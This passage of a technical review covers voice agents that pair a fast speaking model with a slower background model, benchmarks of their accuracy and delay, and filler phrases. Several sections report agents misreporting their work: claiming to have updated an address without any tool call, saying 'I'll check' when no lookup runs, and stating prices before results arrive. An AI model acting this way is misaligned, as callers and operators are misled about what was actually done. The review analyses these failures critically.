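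r = words heard / words in the full question

Below r = 0.5, the simulator received only the conversation up to that point and had to guess. From 0.5 to 0.65, it also received the correct reply but could use only keywords from it. From 0.65 to 0.8, it had to include some different content. From 0.8 to 0.95, it could not copy the reply word for word, and above 0.95 it could use the reply freely. At r = 1, the correct reply was used as the guidance.

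In these examples, the correct reply starts to arrive as the user finishes speaking, apart from small random shifts in timing. In live use, the background model still has to write the reply at that point. The speaking model has therefore had little training in starting a reply without the right guidance, which it must do in nearly every conversation.

Kuroki and colleagues tested KAME on spoken questions from MT-Bench, a set of two-part questions whose answers a language model grades from 1 to 10. They used only the reasoning, science and humanities questions, since tasks such as coding do not suit speech. They compared KAME with Moshi, which they trained on the same dialogues to make the comparison fair, and with Unmute, a cascade that waits for the complete question before answering.

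| System | Reasoning | Science | Humanities | Average | Median response delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi | 1.32 | 1.94 | 2.88 | 2.05 | 0.0 s |
| KAME with GPT-4.1 | 5.44 | 6.65 | 7.19 | 6.43 | 0.0 s |
| Unmute with GPT-4.1 | 7.08 | 8.35 | 7.67 | 7.70 | 2.1 s |
| KAME's last guidance, graded as text | 6.48 | 8.34 | 8.56 | 7.79 | – |

KAME closed most of the score gap between Moshi and the cascade without adding delay. Replacing GPT-4.1 with Claude Opus 4.1 required no retraining and gave an average score of 6.23. The last row is the most relevant to premature claims. By the end of each session, the background model had written a reply that scored 7.79, about as good as the cascade's, but the reply the user heard scored 6.43.

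Kuroki and colleagues attribute this gap to the early start. They tested this by making the speaking model wait a set time before replying. Scores rose with the first increases in delay, but the benefit shrank as the delay grew, which they attribute to a lack of long pauses in the training dialogues. This is good evidence that starting early reduces accuracy, but it does not show that waiting would close the whole gap. Some of the loss could occur when the speaking model turns the text guidance into speech, as it does in MoshiRAG. The grading may also exaggerate the gap, because KAME sometimes changes its answer when new guidance contradicts what it has just said, and the grader marks the transcript down for repetition.

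### Learning to ignore bad guidance

Writing simulated guidance for every dialogue takes a lot of resources, which kept KAME from learning from large collections of real speech. Yaguchi, Kubo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Natural Conversational Behavior in Tandem Speech-to-Speech Models with Randomized Guidance*, avoided this by keeping the correct reply as the final guidance and filling the earlier slots with random replies from other conversations, each between half and twice as long as the correct one. They reasoned that the speaking model mainly has to learn which guidance to use and which to ignore, so the bad guidance doesn't have to be realistic.

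Four versions of KAME, trained on the same synthetic dialogues, were graded on 30 MT-Bench questions. The version trained with random guidance scored 6.09, and the one trained with the original simulated guidance scored 5.54. A version trained with guidance chosen to resemble the correct reply more or less closely scored 6.14, and one that saw only the correct reply scored 5.12. The stated errors, of 0.05 or less, come from grading the same recordings three times, so they leave out variation between sets of questions and between training runs. The 6.09 and 6.14 are effectively equal. The half-point advantage over simulated guidance is more promising, but the original simulated guidance scored 6.43 in the first KAME paper and 5.54 here, so these scores depend heavily on the set-up.

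The cheaper method let Yaguchi and colleagues train KAME on 3,800 hours of podcast conversation. KAME then took over smoothly after the user finished in 51% of test turns, up from 41%, and an AI judge found its speech more natural. Its MT-Bench score fell to 5.04, still far above Moshi's 1.96.

Neither kind of training addresses the opening words of a reply. A speaking model that correctly ignores irrelevant guidance must still produce speech, using only its own knowledge until better guidance arrives. The podcast training may even encourage the model to start speaking early, because the researchers joined the speakers' turns end to end, without the original silences.

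### GPT‑Live in service

ChatGPT's GPT‑Live also pairs a speaking model with a background model, which was GPT‑5.5 at launch. OpenAI uses the term "delegation" for handing work to the background model. Developers who build on GPT‑Live choose the background model, which can come from another company.

Uberti and Malkani explain that audio travels between the user's device and the voice model separately from delegated work, so a slow tool call delays its own result but cannot interrupt the sound. In the clinic example, if the database stalled, GPT‑Live could still listen, acknowledge the caller and answer other questions, but it would not have the price.

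Much of the engineering therefore went into getting results back sooner. When a voice session opens, the server also opens a session with the background model and has it process the conversation's initial context, so the first delegated question doesn't have to wait for that step. Later requests use the same session, which stays open for the rest of the conversation. OpenAI also adjusted the background model's reasoning effort, output length and number of exchanges with tools to get faster responses, so the demand for speed also affects the model that is meant to have time to think. Uberti and Malkani warn that the voice model "cannot hide an arbitrarily slow response", and they count the full round trip to the background model as part of the time available for replying.

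Errors can occur both when the fast model hands a question to the slower one and when the answer comes back. OpenAI's delegation guide describes two arrangements: OpenAI can run the background model and supply it with the conversation, or the developer's software can do both. In the second arrangement, the software receives a request for help from GPT‑Live that contains an identifier and a time but not the question. The software has to infer what the caller wants from the transcript, which may contain mistakes or break off mid-phrase.

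In the developer-run arrangement, the software labels what it sends back as something to say aloud or as background information. While the clinic's lookup is running, it could send "Checking the price, no result yet" as background. When the lookup finishes, it could send "A first visit costs 180 dollars" to be spoken. OpenAI trained GPT‑Live, the speaking model, to paraphrase the text it is meant to speak, so the caller hears its paraphrase of that sentence. The caller may not hear the answer even if the lookup finishes, because an interruption can cut off the speech while the work behind it continues.

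The developer has only partial control over what GPT‑Live says while the slower model works. By default, GPT‑Live automatically acknowledges a delegated request. The developer can delay that acknowledgement, by 800 ms in the guide's example, and cancel it before it starts. But according to the guide, GPT‑Live may still speak unprompted, so a developer who needs guaranteed silence has to control audio playback.

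OpenAI has released little information about the speaking model. The newsletter article *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* lists the model's size, training data and architectural details among the things the company did not disclose at launch. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much weaker the speaking model is than the one behind it.

### Gemini 3.8 Live

Google released two voice models on 15 September 2026, Gemini 3.8 Live and Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking. In *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.8 Live Extended Thinking* (2026), Ouyang and Jaganathan call them Google's most advanced models for live dialogue. The standard model is cheaper, is built for large numbers of conversations, and can run tool calls while it talks, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Launches Gemini 3.8 Live And Extended Thinking* (2026). Extended Thinking adds multi-step reasoning and fills the wait with phrases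 such as "Let me check that". Developers can set its reasoning to low, medium or high, according to Newsbricks' *Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking Debuts With Advanced Voice*.

Google had described background tool calls before this release. Google Cloud's *Asynchronous function calling with Gemini Live API* explains that waiting for a tool call can leave the user in silence, so by default the Live API lets the model keep listening and speaking while the tool runs. These accounts don't specify whether Extended Thinking passes its reasoning to a second model, as GPT‑Live does, or uses one model for everything. Either way, the user can hear speech before a tool returns its result.

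### Deciding when to ask for help

A background model can improve an answer only if the system consults it. KAME always consults it, so it never has to decide when to do so, but Go and colleagues object that this wastes computing on calls the conversation does not need. MoshiRAG and GPT‑Live leave the decision to the speaking model, which is usually less able than the background model to judge whether an answer is right. A speaking model that has learned "120 dollars" from an old web page may state that figure fluently, with nothing to suggest that it needs checking.

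In MoshiRAG, Moshi learned when to produce the trigger only from where it appeared in the synthetic training conversations. Chien and colleagues hope to tie the decision to the difficulty of the question or train it by reinforcement learning. According to OpenAI's introductory guide, developers using GPT‑Live write a short prompt that describes when to delegate, and the voice model applies it. A clinic can set the background model to call a tool every time, but that setting has no effect if GPT‑Live answers the price question without delegating.

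A simple calculation shows what missed requests could cost. If the speaking model delegates a share d of the questions, then

overall accuracy = d × accuracy with help + (1 − d) × accuracy alone

On TriviaQA, MoshiRAG with GPT-4.1 scored 78.2%, and Moshi with the same training but no retrieval scored 29.7%. If these are the accuracies with and without help, the overall score would fall by about five percentage points for every additional 10% of questions that the model fails to delegate. This estimate applies if those questions are typical. The drop would be smaller if they were mainly questions the model could answer correctly by itself, and larger if they were mainly ones it answered fluently but wrongly. The model may also have failed to delegate some questions in the 78.2% result, in which case its score with help on every question would be higher.

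There seems to be no public figure for how often GPT‑Live or Gemini 3.8 Live answers alone when it should have passed the request to the slower model. The benchmark results that OpenAI published with its September release measure the whole system, so either model could have caused a failed task.

Go and colleagues made the closest measurement when they ran MoshiRAG on the 100 spoken tool-use requests in Full-Duplex-Bench-v3. MoshiRAG scored 0.74 out of 1 for selecting the right tools and passed 28% of the scenarios. Their own system, which uses the same kind of trigger but was trained partly on tool use, scored 0.86 and passed 47%. A missed trigger would lower the tool-selection score, but so would a misheard request or a wrong choice by the background model.

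In the freight test by Popoca Moran and colleagues, GPT‑Live used tools only about half as often as the two cascades. This could be partly because it failed to delegate some requests that needed a lookup, but it may also have reused earlier results or given more replies that didn't need one.

Developers could measure how often GPT‑Live answers without consulting the slower model, because OpenAI's interface sends them a notice each time GPT‑Live delegates. A clinic, for example, could play it a few hundred recorded questions about prices and appointments and pick out the replies that came without a notice. Checking those replies against the clinic's records would separate harmless shortcuts, such as repeating a price already retrieved, from invented answers.

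The clinic could also have other software start some price lookups, so that the decision isn't left entirely to the speaking model. According to OpenAI's guide, a developer's software can follow the transcript as it grows and start a lookup without waiting for the model to request one. A program could fetch the price whenever "how much" or "cost" appears in the transcript and send it to GPT‑Live, although the price could still arrive after the model has given its first figure.

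## How much accuracy is lost when a voice agent answers fast?

Voice agents make more mistakes than text models on the same work, but answering fast accounts for only part of the difference. An agent may also mishear the caller, run on a smaller model, or lose accuracy because it has to produce speech. Most published comparisons don't separate these causes, so the gap they report does not measure how much accuracy a few more seconds of thought would add.

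### The same tasks by voice and in text

The most direct comparison comes from *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), which uses 278 customer-service tasks from an existing test of text agents. The tasks include exchanging an item, changing a flight and sorting out a phone bill. A simulated caller brings them to voice agents in live calls. An agent completes a task if the company's database ends up in the right state and the caller has heard what they needed to know.

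GPT-5, a text model that reasons before it answers, completed 85% of the tasks. Voice agents from OpenAI, Google and xAI completed 31% to 51% when the caller had an American accent and a quiet line. They completed 26% to 38% with background noise, interruptions and a range of accents.

Much of this gap also exists between text models. GPT-4.1, which does not reason before it answers, completed 54% of the tasks in text, only three percentage points more than the best voice agent.

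| Tasks completed (%) | Retail | Airline | Telecom | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, text with reasoning | 81 | 83 | 90 | 85 |
| GPT-4.1, text without reasoning | 76 | 53 | 34 | 54 |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5, voice, clean audio | 71 | 48 | 28 | 49 |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5, voice, noise and accents | 45 | 40 | 21 | 35 |

With clean audio, the voice agent was five or six points behind GPT-4.1 on every type of task. GPT-5's lead over GPT-4.1 varied far more, from five points in retail to 56 in telecom. This suggests, but does not prove, that the voice agent lost the most accuracy on tasks that called for reasoning. GPT-5 is also a newer model, and xAI's voice agent did better on telecom (58%) than on retail (48%).

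Two people then examined 91 failed calls and labelled the first serious error in each. The first group of calls involved tasks that text models completed but most voice agents did not, and the second involved tasks that most voice agents completed only with clean audio. The agent, rather than the simulated caller, made the first serious error in 79% of the failures in the first group and 90% in the second. Across both groups, the agent's faulty logic caused 29 failures and its mishearing caused 26. Mishearing did the most damage when callers had to identify themselves, because the agent could not access an account without the correct name or email address.

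In another 12 calls, the first error was a hallucination, meaning the agent made something up. One agent told the caller "I've updated your shipping address" without making a tool call.

### Causes that have nothing to do with speed

Ray and colleagues also added each difficulty separately to the retail tasks. Accents alone reduced the agents' average success rate from 55% to 44%, and noise alone reduced it to 51%. The success rate of xAI's agent fell from 48% to 30% when callers had accents, while that of Google's barely changed. More time to think would not necessarily help an agent that has misheard the question.

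Producing speech can lower accuracy too. For *Audio MultiChallenge*, Gosai, Vuong and colleagues (2025) recorded 452 conversations with 47 speakers and checked whether each model's final reply met a list of requirements. Models that could answer in text or audio met every requirement in 19.4% of conversations when they produced text and 16.8% when they produced audio. The judge read the text version of every reply, so mispronunciation cannot explain the difference.

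The gap looks even wider on hard questions. *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 voice systems on 2,931 spoken questions. The systems that responded within 1.5 seconds got about 10% right, while the best text models averaged 54%. On competition maths, GPT-5 scored 74.8% and OpenAI's voice model GPT-realtime scored 6.1%.

Speed alone does not explain that difference in accuracy, because the systems also differed in size and training. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot establish a cause. They also found that giving voice systems more time to think barely helped, so those models apparently could not use it. A system that combined GPT-5 for reasoning with a faster model for speaking did better, but still fell well short of GPT-5 in text.

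Comparisons between voice agents have the same weakness. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* tested six systems on 100 recorded requests from real people. A system passed if it called exactly the right tools with the right details. The times below are averages, measured from the end of the user's speech.

| System | Passed (%) | Interrupted the user (%) | First tool call (s) | First word (s) | Answer (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
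| GPT-Realtime | 60 | 13.5 | 3.9 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| Gemini Live 3.1 | 54 | 19.2 | 2.2 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| Gemini Live 2.5 | 49 | 14.1 | 4.6 | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| Cascade | 45 | 33.0 | 3.2 | 8.8 | 10.1 |
| Grok | 43 | 25.5 | 0.6 | 6.0 | 6.7 |
| Ultravox | 41 | 47.9 | 6.0 | 3.9 | 8.4 |

Faster systems were not less accurate in this comparison. Gemini Live 3.1 answered soonest and had the second-highest pass rate, while the cascade was slowest and ranked fourth. But Gemini's average makes it look better than it was, because it never spoke in 22 of the 100 cases, including almost half of the hard requests and none of the easy ones. In most of the silent cases, it had called a tool but did not report the result.

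Ultravox was the only system that, on average, began speaking before it called a tool. It was the fastest to start speaking but the second slowest to give the answer. The researchers attribute part of that delay to Ultravox finishing a filler phrase before starting the tool call. Speaking early can therefore make the caller wait longer for the information.

### One model with more or less reasoning

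A cleaner test changes only how much a model reasons. Gosai and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Flash on their recorded conversations, and it passed 40.0% with reasoning and 26.1% without. Both versions heard the same audio and answered in text, so neither mishearing nor speech output should account for the 14-point difference. A much smaller open model, MiMo Audio 7B, gained only one point from reasoning, so extra time to reason does not help every model equally. The researchers did not report the delays.

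OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2, released in spring 2026, lets developers choose from five levels of reasoning, from minimal to "xhigh". *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* reports that the model scored 71.8% with minimal reasoning and 96.6% with high reasoning on Big Bench Audio, a set of 1,000 spoken reasoning puzzles. The first audio arrived after 1.12 seconds on minimal and 2.33 seconds on high. The minimal setting therefore responded about 1.2 seconds sooner, but its error rate was 28.2% rather than 3.4%.

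The puzzles include counting the fruits in a list and working out whether a set of directions leads back to the starting point. Three of the four types have only two possible answers, so a score of 71.8% is less impressive than it looks, since guessing on those three alone would give an overall score of about 38%.

OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* reports that GPT-Realtime-2 with high reasoning scored 15.2 points above the older GPT-Realtime-1.5, but this comparison changes both the model and the reasoning. The older model scored 81.4%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new voice model brings GPT-5-level reasoning to real-time conversations*. The new model scored lower than that with minimal reasoning. Its advantage on these puzzles therefore depended on reasoning, which added more than 15.2 points within the new model.

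The same tests have also been run on other models at two settings. The table uses November 2026 figures from Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*, a ranking by the company that created Big Bench Audio. The last column is the share of live calls with human participants in which the agent carried out the task correctly.

| Model | Reasoning | First audio (s) | Big Bench Audio (%) | τ-Voice (%) | Live calls (%) |
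|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-2 | Minimal | 1.12 | 71.8 | 30.8 | 84.7 |
| GPT-Realtime-2 | High | 1.14 | 96.6 | 39.8 | 89.8 |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 | Minimal | 0.97 | 86.8 | 38.0 | 89.4 |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 | High | 1.21 | 95.8 | 45.7 | 91.5 |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 Mini | Minimal | 0.85 | 62.7 | 22.5 | 76.7 |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 Mini | High | 4.28 | 74.7 | 29.4 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | Minimal | 0.96 | 71.3 | 26.2 | 74.6 |
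| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | High | 2.99 | 96.6 | 37.7 | 71.8 |

More reasoning raised every puzzle score by 9 to 25 points and every τ-Voice score by 7 to 12 points, although GPT-Realtime-2's 30.8% on τ-Voice comes from a single run. On the puzzles, GPT-Realtime-2 made most of its gain by the medium setting, where it scored 93.3%. The leaderboard has no result for "low", the default setting.

Extra reasoning shows much less benefit in the live calls. In Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard*, three models were tested at both minimal and high reasoning, and for each model the 95% confidence intervals for the two settings overlap. Many of these calls involve simple jobs, such as booking a dental check-up or ordering two pizzas, so extra reasoning may have little to improve.

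The delays are harder to interpret. GPT-Realtime-2's delay on high fell from 2.33 seconds in the spring to 1.14 in November, while its puzzle score stayed the same. Artificial Analysis does not explain the change. Its *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* defines the delay as ending at the first sound of any kind, and GPT-Realtime-2 can open with a filler phrase. If it now does so more often, the first sound would come sooner without the answer coming any sooner. The spring figures are therefore a better guide than the November ones to how much delay reasoning adds, though they too stop at the first sound.

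### Answering without looking anything up

An agent can also save time by answering from memory instead of searching. *Stream RAG* (Arora, Khan and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on accuracy by asking a small speech model, Qwen2.5-Omni, 1,862 spoken factual questions. The model got 11.1% right from memory and 26.3% right when given results from a web search and a database of facts. After being trained to use such results, it got 34.2% right.

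The rise from 11.1% to 34.2% therefore reflects both retrieval and extra training. Arora and colleagues did not report the trained model's score without retrieval, so the fairest estimate of retrieval's effect comes from the untrained model, which lost 15 points when it answered from memory. When the same model answered in text, it lost almost 25 points, scoring 15.0% from memory and 39.6% with retrieval.

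The model also lost points in producing speech. Given the same search results, it scored 13 points lower in speech than in text before training, and less than six points lower after training. A slower reply would not recover those points if the model still produced speech in the same way.

Retrieval increased the median delay before the first audio from 1.3 to 5.9 seconds. Writing the search request took 0.6 seconds, getting the results took 2.8, and starting the spoken reply took 2.5. Sending searches while the user was still speaking reduced the total to 5.3 seconds and hardly changed accuracy compared with the 34.9% scored by a model with similar training and no early searches.

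For this model, answering from memory saved about four and a half seconds and gave up more than half of the correct answers.

### Is the gap closing?

The best voice agents have improved quickly on customer-service tasks. Sierra's update *𝜏-voice* reports that the best voice agent scored 30% on the company's own test in August 2025 and 67% in April 2026. The best text models scored about 85%. Sierra attributes most of the latest gain to an xAI model that reasons before it acts.

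Artificial Analysis runs the test separately and gave that xAI model only 52.1%, so scores from the two organisations should not be mixed. That was the highest score in its ranking in June 2026 (Artificial Analysis, 2026), but by November five systems had passed it by a wide margin.

| System | τ-Voice (%) | Big Bench Audio (%) | Live calls (%) | First audio (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phonic 1, high reasoning | 79.9 | 98.9 | 92.3 | 0.61 |
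| GPT‑Live with Astra, medium reasoning | 74.5 | 90.1 | 87.4 | 1.34 |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 71.6 | 98.5 | 94.8 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking, high reasoning | 68.6 | 97.7 | 89.1 | 1.35 |
| GPT‑Live with Sol, low reasoning | 59.3 | 89.0 | 90.9 | 1.24 |
| GPT-Realtime, August 2025 | 30.4 | 83.3 | 89.4 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 30.1 | 91.7 | 93.2 | 1.18 |

These τ-Voice scores appear to come from the original version of the test, because the older models' results match those from June. Artificial Analysis has added a second version and warns that scores from the two versions are not comparable.

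The leading voice agent now scores about five points below the 85% that text models reached in the spring. The two figures come from different test runs, and the current gap is larger if text models have improved since then. Still, the gap is much smaller than it was a year ago.

The improvement is not universal, since the standard Gemini 3.8 Live scored no better on τ-Voice than OpenAI's model from August 2025. The Extended Thinking version scored more than twice as high, though reasoning may not be the only difference between the two versions. In the live calls, however, the standard version did slightly better.

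The two GPT‑Live rows also show that a fast first sound no longer means a hasty answer. The version with Astra as its background model and more reasoning scored 15 points higher on τ-Voice than the version with Sol, but its first audio came only 0.1 seconds later. The speaking model can talk before the background model finishes, so the time to first audio does not show how long a caller waits for the result.

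A voice agent that scores near 100% on Big Bench Audio may still do poorly on harder reasoning. The August 2025 version of GPT-Realtime already scored 83.3% on that benchmark, but GPT-Realtime scored 6.1% on competition maths when Lin and colleagues tested it.

Reliability is also a problem. *EVA-Bench*, published in May 2026, tested 12 systems on 213 service-desk scenarios and ran each scenario several times. To pass on accuracy, an agent had to complete the task, keep to the facts and policies, and say names and numbers correctly. To pass on experience, it had to reply at the right time, keep its answers short and move the conversation forward. No system passed more than half of its conversations on both measures. On accuracy, the share of scenarios a system passed at least once was a median of 44 percentage points higher than the share it passed every time. These results predate GPT‑Live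 and Gemini 3.8 Live.

### The missing number

None of these tests reports how often an agent makes a premature claim. An agent could quote the clinic's caller the wrong price and still pass a test that checks only whether the booking was correct.

The simulated tools in τ-Voice and *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* respond instantly, which removes most of the wait that can lead an agent to speak too soon. Ray and colleagues counted only the first serious error in selected failed calls, and an agent can also invent something after a tool has returned its result, so the 12 hallucinations they found don't give a rate of premature claims.

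*Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* has a separate score for what the agent says, but its judge receives only the expected action and a transcript of the agent's speech. The judge is instructed not to penalise extra details such as prices and confirmation numbers, so an invented price could pass.

Big Bench Audio has a similar limitation. In May 2026, Artificial Analysis updated its judge to recognise a correct final answer even when the reply discusses wrong answers first. That is reasonable for a test of reasoning, but it means a false start doesn't necessarily lower the score.

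*EVA-Bench* comes closest to measuring this loss. Its faithfulness judge compares the agent's actions and statements with the tool results and the company's policies, so it should catch a misstated fee. But a conversation needs only half the maximum faithfulness score to pass, and the score does not distinguish a fee stated before the lookup finished from one misreported afterwards.

To measure premature claims, researchers would need to delay each tool's result by a few seconds and count every factual statement that depends on the result but comes before it, including correct guesses. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* already records when the agent says each word and calls each tool, so slowing down its tools would be a practical place to start.

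## What do filler phrases do, and when do they mislead?

Voice agents fill silence with hesitation sounds, compliments, opinions and restatements of the question, as well as phrases like "let me check that". The table sorts these fillers by how much they assert, using the example of the caller who asks a clinic what a first visit costs.

| Type | Example | What the caller may take it to mean | When it misleads |
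|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | "Um…" | A short delay is coming | The agent is not working on anything |
| Connective | "Well," or "So," | The reply will relate to the question in a certain way | The reply goes another way |
| Acknowledgement | "Good question." | The agent heard and understood | The agent misheard |
| Report of work | "Let me check that." | The agent is looking at the clinic's records | No lookup is running |
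| Opening with content | "First visits are quite affordable." | A fact about the clinic | The record shows otherwise |

The last type is already a premature claim, although it often serves as filler.

### Does "um" mean anything?

*Using uh and um in spontaneous speaking* (Clark and Fox Tree, 2002) argued that "uh" and "um" are ordinary English words. On this account, speakers use them to announce a delay they expect, with "uh" for a short delay and "um" for a longer one. The listener can then infer, for example, that the speaker is searching for a word or wants to keep talking. Clark and Fox Tree's main evidence was a large collection of British conversation in which trained transcribers had marked the pauses.

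O'Connell and Kowal (2005) used acoustic software to measure pauses in six media interviews with Hillary Clinton. Most instances of "uh" and "um" had no silent pause after them, and the pauses that did follow were about as long after "uh" as after "um". One practised public speaker is a narrow sample, but the result casts doubt on pause lengths that transcribers judged by ear. Corley and Stewart (2008) reviewed the wider evidence and concluded that listeners are very sensitive to these sounds, but there is little sign that speakers produce them on purpose.

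For a voice agent, the effect of fillers on listeners matters more than the dispute over what human speakers intend, because the agent's "um" comes from a designer's script or from training on human speech. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier studies of this effect. In those studies, simple fillers such as "uh" could make a robot seem less intelligent and less likeable, but fuller ones, such as "let me think" with a matching gesture, did not.

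### Fixed phrases and preambles

The simplest way to produce a filler is to write it in advance. NVIDIA's *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (2026) describes an open full-duplex model that lets developers attach a message to each tool, such as "Sure, let me calculate that for you" for a body-mass calculator. When the model calls that tool, the software speaks the message while the tool runs. NVIDIA advises developers to match the length of the message to the expected wait and to leave it out for fast tools.

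With this design, callers cannot interrupt to correct themselves while the tool runs. The software still transcribes what they say but does not use it to produce the reply. A caller who says "no, I meant a follow-up visit" during the filler will still hear the result of the first lookup.

OpenAI's models generate their own preambles, such as "I'm checking that now." For a model earlier than GPT-Realtime-2, OpenAI's *Realtime Prompting Guide* (2026) told developers to ask for a short line like this before every tool call, partly to mask the delay. GPT-Realtime-2 produces preambles by default. The Next Web (2026) reports that voice teams had been imitating this feature with prompts before the model's release.

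In its prompting guide for GPT-Realtime-2, OpenAI recommends that the model say one short sentence immediately before reasoning or calling a tool, but skip it when the answer is ready, the audio is unclear or the tool is quick. It discourages "Hmm" and "Let me think" and prefers phrases such as "I'll check that order now". These phrases are more informative, but unlike "Hmm" they can be false, as when the model says it will check the order and then answers without checking.

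The guide also recommends a preamble when silence would make the assistant feel unresponsive, which can happen while the model is only reasoning. It calls for the preamble to describe the action the model is taking, but a model that has learned to say "I'll check" before tool calls may also say it when it has no record to look up.

### Connectives from a small model

*Discourse-Aware Dual-Track Streaming Response for Low-Latency Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system, DDTSR, designed to open replies without asserting anything. A small model with 0.6 billion parameters supplies an opening connective, and a model with 8 or 32 billion parameters writes the rest. The small model works from the unfinished transcript, so it can have a connective ready by the time the user stops speaking.

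The system speaks the connective only if the small model is confident enough:

confidence = 1 − (average entropy of the candidate connectives / 2)

Entropy is low when the model puts most of its probability on a few next tokens and high when it spreads that probability over many. The researchers required a confidence above 0.45 on everyday conversation, which means an average entropy below 1.1. On factual questions they required only 0.15, or an entropy below 1.7. Because the larger model's answer does not exist yet, the score can measure only how sure the small model is of its connective, not whether the connective will suit that answer.

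The table gives the average delay before the first audio. The middle column shows a system that also uses a small model for the connective but waits for the complete transcript.

| Test | Large model | Ordinary cascade (ms) | Connective after full transcript (ms) | DDTSR (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday conversation | 8B | 1,003 | 861 | 548 |
| Everyday conversation | 32B | 1,124 | 923 | 549 |
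| Factual questions | 8B | 931 | 854 | 741 |
| Factual questions | 32B | 1,022 | 991 | 828 |

DDTSR cut the delay by 19% to 51% compared with the ordinary cascade. The gain was larger in everyday conversation because 94% of replies there opened with a connective, compared with 38% for factual questions. Replies with a connective began after 515 to 555 ms, and those without one after 855 to 991 ms. Liu and colleagues do not report when the answer itself began.

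They argue that connectives are safe because a connective does not affect whether a reply is true. "Well, a first visit costs 180 dollars" is true whenever the sentence without "well" is true. The argument holds for "well", but their list of connectives also includes "but", "however" and "therefore". If a caller asks whether the first visit is free and the agent begins "However", the caller will expect the answer to be no.

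Some of the training data may include connectives that answer the question. One of the rules for collecting connectives accepts any opening made up entirely of interjections, adverbs and similar words, which seems to let in "yes", a complete answer to a yes/no question. The everyday-conversation data contained 240 different connectives in 1,236 examples, so the small model learned from a much wider range than "well" and "so".

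An AI judge gave DDTSR's replies nearly the same scores for consistency and coherence as the ordinary cascade's, with differences of at most 0.14 points. Seven of the eight differences favoured the cascade. The researchers did not ask people to listen to the replies.

### Fillers that react to the question

*Thinking While Speaking* (Srinivas, Englhardt and colleagues, 2026) presents ConvFill, a system that produces fillers with much more content. A small speaking model of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters runs on a laptop. A background model such as GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7 receives the transcript at the same time and sends back short factual statements for the speaking model to rephrase conversationally. If the speech is about to run out and no statement has arrived, the software inserts a token that stands for silence. The speaking model then generates a filler from the question,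 the previous turn and what it has already said in this one.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the training conversations, which yielded 290,571 examples, 111,552 of them fillers. Under its instructions, it could not use "Hmm", "Let me think" or "Good question", and had to write lines that react to what the user said, restate the question or offer a brief relevant opinion. This makes the fillers less repetitive, but an opinion about an appointment or a price can turn out to be wrong.

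As with the spoken updates in Ao and colleagues' training data, the writer of each filler already knew the answer. Srinivas and colleagues found that the fillers often hinted at information that would arrive later. They rejected conversations in which a reply contradicted the statements it was based on and, in dialogues adapted from an existing collection, any response that used a name too early. A vaguer hint, such as "that's quite affordable" before the price arrives, could pass these checks and teach the speaking model to guess.

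The next table shows how long the fillers had to last when people used the system. The times run from the finished transcript to the first complete sentence of text, so they exclude speech recognition and synthesis.

| Task | First filler (ms) | First statement from the background model (ms) | Fillers per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation without tools | 542 | 2,947 | 1.16 |
| Questions answered from a database | 976 | 4,852 | 1.34 |
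| Questions about an email inbox | 478 | 7,242 | 2.35 |

On the email task, the speaking model had to talk for almost seven seconds with no information about the inbox. The background model's safety training does not cover these fillers, because the speaking model says them before the background model responds.

### What listeners think of fillers

Maslych and colleagues tested fillers with 54 people who talked to nine characters in virtual reality, including a shop clerk, a hotel receptionist and a museum guide. A language model generated the characters' replies, which started after 1.5, 4.0 or 6.5 seconds. During the wait, the character either did nothing, showed a loading icon with a processing sound, or made a thinking gesture and said something like "Hmm, let's see". Each participant experienced all nine combinations and rated each character afterwards.

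The spoken fillers made characters seem quicker to respond when the delay was 4.0 or 6.5 seconds but made no significant difference at 1.5 seconds. They did not significantly improve ratings of engagement, overall impression, discomfort, competence or willingness to talk to the character again. The loading icon did not significantly improve any rating.

A shorter delay helped much more than a filler did. Of the 54 participants, 31 chose a character that had replied after 1.5 seconds as their favourite, and 33 chose one that had replied after 6.5 seconds as their least favourite. Even so, when the researchers showed them a video of the three ways to handle a wait, 35 preferred the spoken filler with a gesture, 12 preferred the icon, and 7 preferred a wait with neither.

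The spoken filler always came with a gesture, so the experiment cannot show how well speech would work alone, which is all a telephone agent has. When asked which had helped more, 16 participants chose the gestures, 14 chose the voice lines, and 24 said both helped equally.

Srinivas and colleagues ran a smaller study in which 18 people spoke to ConvFill, to a large model that stayed silent while it worked, and to a small model alone. The tasks were the three in the table above, except that the small model could not do the email task. The figures below are average ratings out of 5.

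| Rating | Small model alone | Large model alone | ConvFill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responded promptly enough | 3.44 | 3.46 | 4.24 |
| Sounded natural | 3.61 | 4.41 | 3.83 |
| Gave the information needed | 2.33 | 4.35 | 4.31 |
| Satisfaction | 2.03 | 3.80 | 3.81 |

Participants found ConvFill faster but less natural than the silent large model, and were equally satisfied with both. The researchers report that some participants rated ConvFill as less natural because they were not used to fillers.

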